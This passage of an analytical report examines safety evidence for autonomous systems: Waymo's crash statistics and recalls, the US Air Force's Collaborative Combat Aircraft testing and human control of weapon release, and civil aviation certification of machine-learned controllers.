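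Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because they don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Against drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out this research with Waymo. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by two publications also supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

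These miles combine many software releases and more than one generation of hardware. On the same page, Waymo gives an example from an earlier point in its record, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. If the counting rules have not changed, there were about 46 in the next 200 million miles, less than half the earlier rate. The software may have improved, or the mix of cities may have become easier. Either way, the overall average does not describe the version now on the road.

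Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine data from different versions of a safety technology when they evaluate it, and that splitting the mileage by version would weaken the statistics. This is a good reason to combine the mileage when measuring what Waymo has done for road safety so far. To judge whether the next release is safe, the company runs a separate set of tests beforehand.

### Fatal crashes

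Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for anyone to tell whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo acknowledges this and therefore does not publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million in RAND's *Driving to Safety*, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. A Waymo car was involved in at least one fatal crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. At RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would be expected to have about three deaths over Waymo's total distance, with a 21 per cent chance of one or none. Like the rest of Waymo's comparison, this calculation ignores fault.

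The serious injury figures make a lower death rate likely, because serious injuries and deaths have mostly the same causes. Waymo also says that its cars do not speed, drink or look at phones, and that in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence gives reasonable grounds for optimism, but it can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that human drivers never make.

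### School buses, floods and closed freeways

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, which is illegal throughout the United States when the bus has its stop sign out. The school district in Austin then documented 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. NHTSA thought there had very likely been earlier cases, because the cars had already driven more than 100 million miles.

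Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that software updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* notes that the school district reported at least five violations after Waymo had assured it that the problem was fixed. Waymo recalled the software in December and pointed out that nobody had been hurt.

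On 9 November 2026, almost a year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked for the 2,895 Waymo cars it covered, because most of the known violations had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating how the cars behave around school buses.

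None of the 19 violations in Austin would have changed Waymo's injury figures. A car can pass a stopped school bus many times before a child steps out in front of it, and until then the fault doesn't show up in the crash rate. Peña's claim that the repaired cars were better than human drivers may be true, but checking it would require knowing how often the cars and human drivers each encounter a stopped school bus and how often they fail to stop.

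Other faults also affected the whole fleet:

- Between 2022 and 2024, cars had at least seven slow collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to a recall of 1,212 vehicles, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.
- In April 2026, an empty car drove into a flooded section of road after slowing down but not stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that regulators estimated every one of them had the defect.
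- Cars entered closed construction zones on freeways at least 13 times, in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway incidents. An official who used the 82 per cent figure to support a freeway permit would have applied it to operating conditions the comparison did not cover.

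NHTSA is also investigating a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, its car braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a much higher speed. If that is right, the case counts in the system's favour. Unlike the violations around buses, it provides no evidence about a shared software fault.

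### Why a shared fault changes the arithmetic

Waymo cars with the same software have the same weaknesses, so a condition that causes one car to fail will probably cause the others to fail too. Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently. If one driver misjudges a flooded road in Texas, drivers in Phoenix are no more likely to misjudge one.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars runs for 500 days without a particular dangerous failure. If each car's failures are independent, the fleet has completed 500,000 daily trials, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about one failure in 167,000 car-days. But if the failure happens only when some condition affects the whole city, and all 1,000 cars then fail together, the fleet has been tested on only 500 days, and the upper bound is about one such day in 167.

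A larger fleet adds mileage faster but does not necessarily encounter more infrequent conditions. Doubling the number of robotaxis in San Francisco would double a year's evidence about ordinary junctions, but that year would still include only one winter and perhaps no major earthquake.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm what to do. So many asked at once that replies were delayed. A single car at a dark signal would probably have received its answer and driven on. Testing cars one at a time could not have revealed the problem, because it arose from the number of cars that needed help at once.

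When a fault is already active, the number of failures can be misleading, because 20 violations around school buses may all come from one flaw. The violations show how often the cars meet the situation that exposes the flaw, but they are not 20 independent signs of unreliable software. The flaw stays in every car, and can keep causing violations, until a repair succeeds.

The figures for ordinary crashes still hold. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are spread across five areas and many types of collision, so a single flaw is unlikely to have caused most of them. The average rate in the conditions the cars have met so far is well established, but its confidence interval does not account for the risk of a shared fault in conditions they have not yet met.

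### The case that Waymo's record justifies deployment

A regulator who kept robotaxis off the road until the statistics on deaths were conclusive would also have to accept the injuries they could have prevented. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent about one crash with a serious injury every 8 days, compared with human drivers. The company cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

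Over 271 million miles, Waymo had about 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A fault shared across the fleet would have to cause 55 such crashes to cancel that benefit. The faults known so far have caused far fewer, and most of them hurt nobody. But the fleet has about 3,900 cars, so a fault could cancel the benefit in a single day if it led one car in 70 to seriously injure someone.

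The likelihood of such a day depends largely on how quickly the company can recognise a fault and act on it. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flooded-road incident, which nobody could do with human drivers. The school-bus fault is less reassuring, because the violations continued after the company said it was fixed.

On this evidence, the case for allowing Waymo's cars on city streets is strong. Human drivers also injure people, so an imperfect car can still be the safer choice. But a regulator can allow the service while limiting when and where it runs. The school district in Austin asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when its buses were on the road. SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?* reports that Waymo refused. Months later, though, Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways while it worked on the construction-zone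 fault. The district had asked for a similar limit, and its request was reasonable because it would have kept most of the service running while removing the cars from the one situation in which they had repeatedly failed, until someone had shown that the repair worked.

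## Uncrewed combat aircraft: from test flights to a decision to field them

The US Air Force has far less experience of autonomous flight to judge by than robotaxi regulators have of autonomous driving. In June 2026 it ordered its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) into production, about ten months after the first one flew. These uncrewed jets will fly alongside crewed fighters, carry extra sensors and weapons for them, and take risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. The X-62A had a safety pilot who could disconnect an agent at any moment, but a CCA has nobody on board, so any correction has to come from other software or from a person over a radio link.

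### Two aircraft, each with two layers of software

General Atomics' *GA-ASI Marks Another Aviation First With YFQ-42A CCA Flight Testing* (2025) announced that the YFQ-42A had begun flight tests in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing* (Taylor, 2025) reports that on its first flights the YFQ-44A followed mission plans and operated its own controls while an operator supervised. These flights mainly tested the aircraft and its basic flying, since people had planned the missions.

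Each aircraft has two layers of software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The flight software, which includes the autopilot, does the basic flying. The mission software, or "AI pilot", takes basic directions from a human operator, chooses manoeuvres to carry them out, and controls the flight software.

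Mission software first flew on both aircraft in February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program controlled the YFQ-42A for more than four hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. A person on the ground chose the commands, and Sidekick interpreted them and directed the aircraft. General Atomics says the aircraft carried out the commands "with high accuracy". Even if nothing went wrong, four hours is too short to rule out a rate of one failure every 80 minutes, based on the zero-failure formula.

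Shield AI's Hivemind was the mission software on the YFQ-44A. Taylor (2026), in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*, reports on a flight that tested whether Hivemind could handle changes to its mission in the air and perform some initial operational behaviours. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes a flight that used both Hivemind and Anduril's own program, Lattice, with the aircraft switching from one to the other after the first had completed its tests.

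A government-owned interface standard makes such a switch possible. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the February flights as proof that mission software need not depend on one type of aircraft. The flights are good evidence that the programs can connect to the aircraft and follow instructions, but little evidence of how well the programs would fight.

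| Layer | What it does | Who provides it | Is it learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software | Keeps the aircraft stable, takes off and lands | The aircraft's maker | Apparently not |
| Mission software | Turns an operator's directions into manoeuvres | Competing companies, including Collins, Shield AI and Anduril | Probably in part |
| Human operator | Sets the task and decides whether to release a weapon | The Air Force | Not applicable |

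The answers in the last column are uncertain because the companies publish little about how they built the software. Shield AI trained the agents it flew on the X-62A, so some of Hivemind's behaviour on the YFQ-44A may also come from training. In its contract announcement, Shield AI (2026) says that Hivemind can reroute around obstacles, respond to unexpected conditions and carry out tactics with other aircraft, but the company does not say which of these abilities it trained and which its engineers wrote by hand. Ordinary route-planning code can also steer around an obstacle, so the term "AI pilot" does not show that the software was trained.

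An official needs a list of the learned components, because a reviewer depends much more on tests to judge those than to judge hand-written rules, which the reviewer can read.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

A YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026 after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt and that the company had paused its flights. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

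An autopilot that uses the wrong weight may set the wrong speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft 10 per cent heavier than the weight its autopilot uses needs about 5 per cent more speed to have the same margin at take-off.

An error in the centre of gravity changes how the aircraft responds to its controls. In a simple stable aircraft, the response depends on how far the centre of gravity lies ahead of a fixed reference position called the neutral point. Engineers express this distance as a fraction of the wing's length from front to back:

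static margin = (*x*ₙ − *x*ᵍ) / *c*

Here *x*ₙ and *x*ᵍ are the positions of the neutral point and the centre of gravity, both measured back from the nose, and *c* is the length of the wing from front to back. Suppose the autopilot assumes a margin of 5 per cent and the true margin is 2 per cent. A given movement of the tail then changes the nose's angle to the oncoming air by two and a half times as much as the autopilot expects. The autopilot therefore overcorrects, much as the X-15's did when the gain was too high. These numbers are only an illustration, because General Atomics' statement does not give the size or direction of the real error. Such an error is dangerous just after take-off because the aircraft is slow and close to the ground.

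YFQ-42As had taken off safely during more than seven months of test flights, so the fault probably occurred only with a particular load of fuel or equipment, or was introduced in a newer version of the software.

The fault was in the flight software's calculation of weight and balance, a conventional engineering task, so the crash is not evidence that a learned agent made a bad decision. But the mission software can fly the aircraft only through the flight software, and General Atomics had designed a new high-performance autopilot for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The X-62A's engineers, by contrast, had put their unproven agents behind a trip system that dated from the late 1990s. A CCA that combines new mission software with a new autopilot can have unfamiliar faults in both, with no pilot on board to deal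 with them.

General Atomics changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" approved the change after a joint review with the Air Force. The YFQ-42A flew again on 20 May, 44 days after the crash. Engineers can check this kind of repair well on the ground by running the autopilot with many combinations of fuel and equipment and comparing its calculations with the correct values. Such tests would be stronger evidence that the repair worked than a few safe take-offs, though they would not show whether the new autopilot had other faults.

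The Air Force presented the episode as a success for its approach. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, as saying the service prefers to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Helfrich also told Air & Space Forces Magazine the programme was set up to learn from "failing forward".

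This reasoning is sound but incomplete. The crash destroyed one aircraft and hurt nobody, and in war the same fault could have destroyed many. Uncrewed tests can also be more informative than crewed ones, because no safety pilot cuts a failure short. However, Helfrich's claim that the team had "pushed the envelope" does not fit well with a crash just after take-off, since every flight includes a take-off. Accepting risk in testing also reduces risk in operations only if the programme leaves enough time to find the faults before the aircraft go into service.

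### Production first, combat tests afterwards

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft on 17 June 2026, four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to the air. The awards came four months ahead of schedule, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The Air Force expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. It has since set a goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, according to Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026).

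By then the Air Force had seen the aircraft fly, operate under mission software and carry inert missiles. In April, airmen from its Experimental Operations Unit, who were not engineers or test pilots, had also flown the YFQ-44A to work out how to deploy and maintain it. But no CCA had fired a missile, followed commands from a fighter pilot in the air, or practised air combat tactics in a group. Those tests all took place between July and the end of November.

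The Air Force has a good answer to the charge that it decided too early, because its June 2026 decision did not commit it to trusting any particular mission software in combat. It bought the aircraft and the software separately, as Airforce Technology's *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software* explains. Ten months of flying can show a good deal about an airframe, and the Air Force can replace the software long after the aircraft is built. Six companies may supply that software. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing in the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

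It did, however, create pressure to trust one of them fairly soon, because a fleet of 150 jets is of little use until it has software. In 2012, when he was the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, Kendall used the phrase "acquisition malpractice" for a more extreme case, the decision to put the F-35 into production years before its first test flight. The CCA programme flew its prototypes first, but it still started production before testing the aircraft in the tasks that matter most in combat.

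Buying the software separately also divides the test record. Suppose each of the three competitors' software flies on both aircraft, and the Air Force completes 600 flights without a dangerous failure. For a single unchanged system, those flights would rule out a failure rate above 0.5 per cent. Split evenly among six combinations of aircraft and software, they leave 100 flights each, and the bound for each combination rises to 3 per cent. Some evidence should carry over, since an aircraft's engine does not depend on who wrote the mission software. But faults in how a program and an autopilot work together may appear in only one combination, and every update divides the record further. The Air Force can upgrade mission software rapidly without changing the aircraft, which Shield AI counts as an advantage, but it is one only if testing can keep up.

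The terms of the competition also favour speed. The Air Force chose the three companies for their ability to meet its schedule and cost demands, and will pay the full licence fee only for a combat capability "aligned with warfighter needs and feedback". Paying for results is sensible, but pilots' experience with Auto GCAS suggests that operators' opinion of a system depends heavily on whether it gets in their way on an ordinary flight. They will notice clumsy or confusing software. However, if the trial included no jamming, a supplier could earn excellent feedback with a program that fails whenever an enemy jams its sensors.

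### The missile tests and the operator's decision

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that it fired an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Before the launch, the team flew the aircraft with inert missiles attached to see how they affected its handling. The team then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely in a simulated environment.

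Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had followed by firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target. Firing from an internal bay is harder in one respect, because the missile has to drop through disturbed air without hitting the bay. Both tests mainly checked whether the aircraft could release a weapon safely and pass it the right data. Because the targets were digital, neither test addressed the risk of attacking an airliner by mistake, which is the error that makes people most reluctant to let software choose targets.

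The Air Force says it does not need software with that judgement for now. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator makes every decision to release one. This is more cautious than Kendall's position in May 2024, when he was ready to trust an agent with the decision to launch.

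In the same release, General Dale White says the tests showed that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the operator approves an attack and the aircraft then carries out the steps. But they could describe very different arrangements. The operator might approve one shot at one identified aircraft, or might approve attacks on any hostile aircraft within a certain area for the next ten minutes, with the software deciding which aircraft are hostile.

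The Pentagon's January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 distinguishes between these arrangements. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire. An *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator who approves a single shot is therefore using a semi-autonomous system, while one who approves attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area may well be using an autonomous system.

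The classification matters because a purely semi-autonomous system does not need the two rounds of approval by senior officials that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons. A system with any mode intended to work autonomously needs both, unless an exception in the directive applies, such as the one for certain defences against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews, except for the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

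The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always require a person to approve each shot. It also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and retesting after changes to make sure that safety features still work. By that standard, the missile tests of 2026 were early steps. White called them "operational validation", but the same release describes them as part of developmental testing.

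### How much a fighter pilot can supervise

The Air Force wants the operator to be a fighter pilot flying nearby. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot tested this by using a tablet to direct an MQ-20, a stand-in drone. A year later, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) describes this as "airborne tactical control". Stassis reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, and the software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

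Shield AI says the software was Hivemind. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that within three weeks Hivemind had also flown several CCAs in formation and used tactics for fighting beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) calls this the first "multi-ship" flight of its kind. Under its production contract, Shield AI is developing such behaviours for groups of aircraft "under human supervision", partly to reduce the operator's workload.

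These demonstrations showed that commands can pass between the aircraft and that the software can act on them. An official would also want to know how much the pilot could notice while flying a fighter. A pilot who spends half the mission directing four CCAs, with equal attention to each, watches each one for an eighth of the mission, whereas Uber's operator had only one car to watch and no other job.

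The radio link is another limit. According to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*, the F-22 operates under very strict limits on its radio and sensor emissions because transmissions can reveal a stealth aircraft. Every exchange with a CCA may therefore put the pilot at some risk, even without enemy jamming. If the link fails, a CCA that needs approval for each shot cannot fire. This protects anyone the software might have mistaken for an enemy, but it may lead to the loss of the fighter the CCA was supposed to defend.

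The policy of human approval will probably be hardest to maintain here. Kendall warned in 2023 that a force with a human in the loop would lose. A commander who agrees with him, and has 150 CCAs and a jammed network, will want the software to fire without human approval. The Air Force should therefore test how well the software identifies targets long before anyone proposes to rely on it. A record of shots that people approved would only partly substitute for those tests, because it would include the operators' corrections.

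### Who checks the results

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed how the Air Force tested AI. Their committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended putting a senior officer or official in charge of creating one. It also wanted testing to continue after systems entered service, since their data and surroundings would keep changing. These findings date from shortly before the X-62A's dogfights, and the Pentagon has since issued the guidebook and manual on testing autonomous systems.

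That manual excluded reinforcement learning, so testers of the CCA would have to work out many details themselves if a supplier used it to train air combat tactics. For example, they would have to decide how to sample the situations an agent might meet and when a new version needs a new test.

They will have less help from the Pentagon's independent test office. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. He said it did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned it would damage oversight.

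The services' own test agencies have always run most of the tests, and they can still plan good trials of the CCA. The office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports the results to Congress, independently of the service that wants the aircraft. With half the staff, it will probably have to cover fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. The cut comes at a bad time, because learned software needs more scrutiny than the conventional systems the office was used to.

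### The failed trials of 2025

Boats and drones from several companies failed in trials during 2025, and press accounts show how uncrewed systems can fail when conditions aren't prepared carefully enough. That August, Reuters reported on two US Navy tests off California. In one, a drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic made one of the boats and BlackSea the other. In the second test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

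Reuters, citing a person familiar with the incidents, reported that the causes included human error, software failures, and breakdowns in communication between the boats' own control systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The communication breakdowns are directly relevant to the CCA, whose mission and flight software also come from different companies. A shared standard can ensure that messages have the right format, but it can't guarantee that the programs will respond sensibly when a message arrives late or when one of them has already stopped working.

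In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described several failures of Anduril's systems. More than a dozen of its drone boats had failed during a Navy exercise in May, and sailors had warned of a risk to life. A ground test had damaged the engine of a Fury, the aircraft the Air Force calls the YFQ-44A. A test of a drone-interception system had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The newspaper also reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using one of the company's attack drones after it crashed and missed its targets.

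Anduril replied that such problems are normal in weapons development, that its engineers were making progress, and that tests are meant to expose failures. For the engine, this is persuasive. A programme that never reports a failure may have chosen easy tests, and a fault that damages an engine on the ground gives engineers a chance to fix it before a flight. The YFQ-44A flew within months.

The company's reply is weaker for the boats. A developer can reasonably expect early failures, but it can also plan the trial so that they don't endanger anyone. The soldiers in Ukraine had relied on the drones in combat, so for them the failures were not part of a test. To judge the company's reply in a given case, an official would need to know whether the team had expected this kind of failure, whether people were within reach of it, and whether the same fault came back after the repair. None of the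 press accounts includes all of this information.

A list of failures also omits the total number of attempts. A dozen failures would be a very bad result among 30 boats but might be a good one among thousands of runs. Journalists hear mostly about failures and companies announce mostly successes, so an outsider who counted either would get the failure rate wrong.

### The argument from urgency

Air Force leaders argue that waiting is also dangerous. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, wants to turn promising technology into combat capability "at the pace the threat demands". He mainly means China, which the Pentagon calls its "pacing challenge". If war came before the CCA was ready, some pilots would die flying missions that an uncrewed aircraft could have flown. A test programme that took ten years to prove a very low failure rate could cause more deaths than it prevented. A cheaper fleet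 of uncrewed aircraft might also deter a war.

This argument is serious, and it is stronger for a CCA than for an airliner because a CCA has nobody on board and will mostly fly over ranges in peacetime. The Air Force can reasonably accept a higher rate of lost aircraft than any airline could. But urgency does not justify accepting a higher rate of attacks on the wrong target, because civilians and friendly pilots bear that risk. It also does not address the Red Cross's objection to leaving targeting decisions to software at all.

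Urgency is also a weaker excuse for poor testing than it first appears. An unreliable CCA doesn't protect the pilot who counts on it, and pilots who see one behave dangerously may refuse to fly with it. The Air Force can also partly combine fast production with careful testing by building aircraft now and using them to carry sensors or decoys while it tests the software for combat. Regulators can similarly allow robotaxis on some streets and at some hours but not others.

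General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, says that the uncrewed aircraft will "generate mass", meaning that there will be so many that the force can tolerate losing some. Suppose that each of 150 aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the first day of a war. If they fail independently, the force will lose 15 on average and can be almost certain of having at least 120 left. If they all share one fault that an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of triggering, for example by jamming, the average loss is still 15, but there is a 10 per cent chance of losing the use of all 150 at once.

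An enemy will look for that kind of fault, and peacetime flights are unlikely to reveal it. The Air Force's contracts offer a partial remedy, because they let it license software from any of the six companies at any time in the next six years. Keeping a second program in service on some of the aircraft, rather than relying mainly on one supplier after 2027, would make it less likely that one trick could defeat the whole fleet. The two programs' failures would not be fully independent, and a second program would require more testing, but the extra work may be worthwhile for a fleet whose main advantage is supposed to be its numbers.

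## Civil certification and independent safety limits for learned controllers

The US Air Force can decide for itself how much risk to accept in an uncrewed jet, but the maker of a civil aircraft has to convince a regulator, and a long run of successful flights is not enough. The applicant must show how much harm each failure could cause, how rarely it will happen, and how the engineers kept mistakes out of the design. The last requirement is the hardest for learned controllers to meet, so many engineers leave the controller unproven and surround it with a simpler system that they can verify.

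### Failure rates that follow from severity

Designers begin by listing what each function of the aircraft does. For each one, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or acted at the wrong moment, and they grade the worst outcome. The grade determines how rare the failure has to be. For large airliners, the usual targets are these:

| Grade | Worst outcome | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
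|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

Smaller aircraft have easier targets. For the smallest single-engined aeroplanes, FAA guidance has accepted about one catastrophic failure per million hours.

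Engineers can estimate such rates for a pump or a valve from records of wear. Software does not wear out, but it fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and nobody can run enough tests to measure a rate of one in a billion. Regulators therefore ask for evidence of careful work instead of a measured failure rate, and they ask for more of it at the higher levels. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

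American military programmes grade risk differently. Under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E, which Hobbs and Li summarise, an outcome is catastrophic if it kills someone or costs at least $10 million. The loss of an empty jet worth more than that therefore gets the same grade as a death, and an official who sees only the grade cannot tell whether the programme is risking a life or an empty jet.

### Why a trained network fits the software rules badly

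To meet DO-178C, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until they can write code from them. They also trace the code back to the requirements. Code that serves no requirement is suspect, because it may do something nobody asked for. Testers record which parts of the code their tests run, and they have to find out why any part was missed.

Each small network in the ACAS Xu prototype had more than 10,000 parameters, and engineers cannot trace the value of any one of them to a requirement. The code that runs such a network is short, and it multiplies and adds in much the same way for every input. A handful of tests can therefore run every line of the code and still provide almost no evidence about whether the advisories are safe.

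*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, describes the same gap. Existing rules assume that people design software for other people to understand, but training produces a low-level design that engineers cannot trace directly to the aircraft's requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed filling the gap with a process called *learning assurance*. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, which turns the drawing into a W. Developers specify what the training data must cover, check that it does, train the model, and test it on separate data. They then check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. EASA regards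 learning assurance as a key step towards certifying learned components.

The FAA tried the W-shaped process on a Daedalean system that finds runways with a camera. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), which carries the company's announcement, the system was tested on two flights and 18 approaches in Florida, with FAA staff on board. It detected a runway almost 5 kilometres away that was not in its training data. Even 18 perfect approaches would not rule out a failure rate of one in seven. The FAA was mainly studying whether the process could meet the intent of FAA rules, and the flights were a small part of a 140-page report.

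Learning assurance makes the training easier to audit but does not make the network's reasoning readable. Its success depends on whether the developers listed the right conditions when they specified the data. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* similarly argues that high accuracy is not enough unless engineers also know where the model stops being reliable.

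### The rules in December 2026

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan and imposes no requirements. The agency wants to start with low-risk uses, learn from them, and rely where it can on standards written with industry. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing during use. Each version of an agent on the X-62A would count as learned. The FAA has no settled method for approving learning AI, which would include the network that adapted during flights of NASA's F-15.

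EASA has gone further towards actual rules. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), final since April 2022, is a special condition, an extra requirement for products with features that the existing rules did not foresee. EASA also has a concept paper with more detailed guidance, which sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 assists a person and level 2 works with one. In mid-2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. This brings the guidance much closer to covering a learned controller that flies alone. The issue was still a proposal when comments closed on 12 August.

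EASA describes its separate rule proposal of November 2025 as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the comment period had ended, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

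The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is also late. The committee began work in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what such a standard would need. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a target of 31 December 2026.

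The first issue, when published, will not cover an agent like those on the X-62A. The issue is limited to models that learn from examples with known answers and do not change in use. It also goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it for a component whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic under the airliner table. SAE International and EUROCAE have deferred reinforcement learning to a second issue, and the working group does not expect even its study of the gaps before June 2027.

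The level C limit is sensible for a method with no service record. The August 2025 draft is weaker in assuming that safety in machine learning is synonymous with performance at set thresholds. The ACAS Xu prototype would have met a threshold on average performance, even though a directed search later found near collisions.

### What regulators have certified

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have certified a learned flight-critical function by December 2026. The systems closest to approval only advise a pilot. Daedalean's PilotEye, for example, uses a neural network to spot other aircraft, birds and gliders in camera images.

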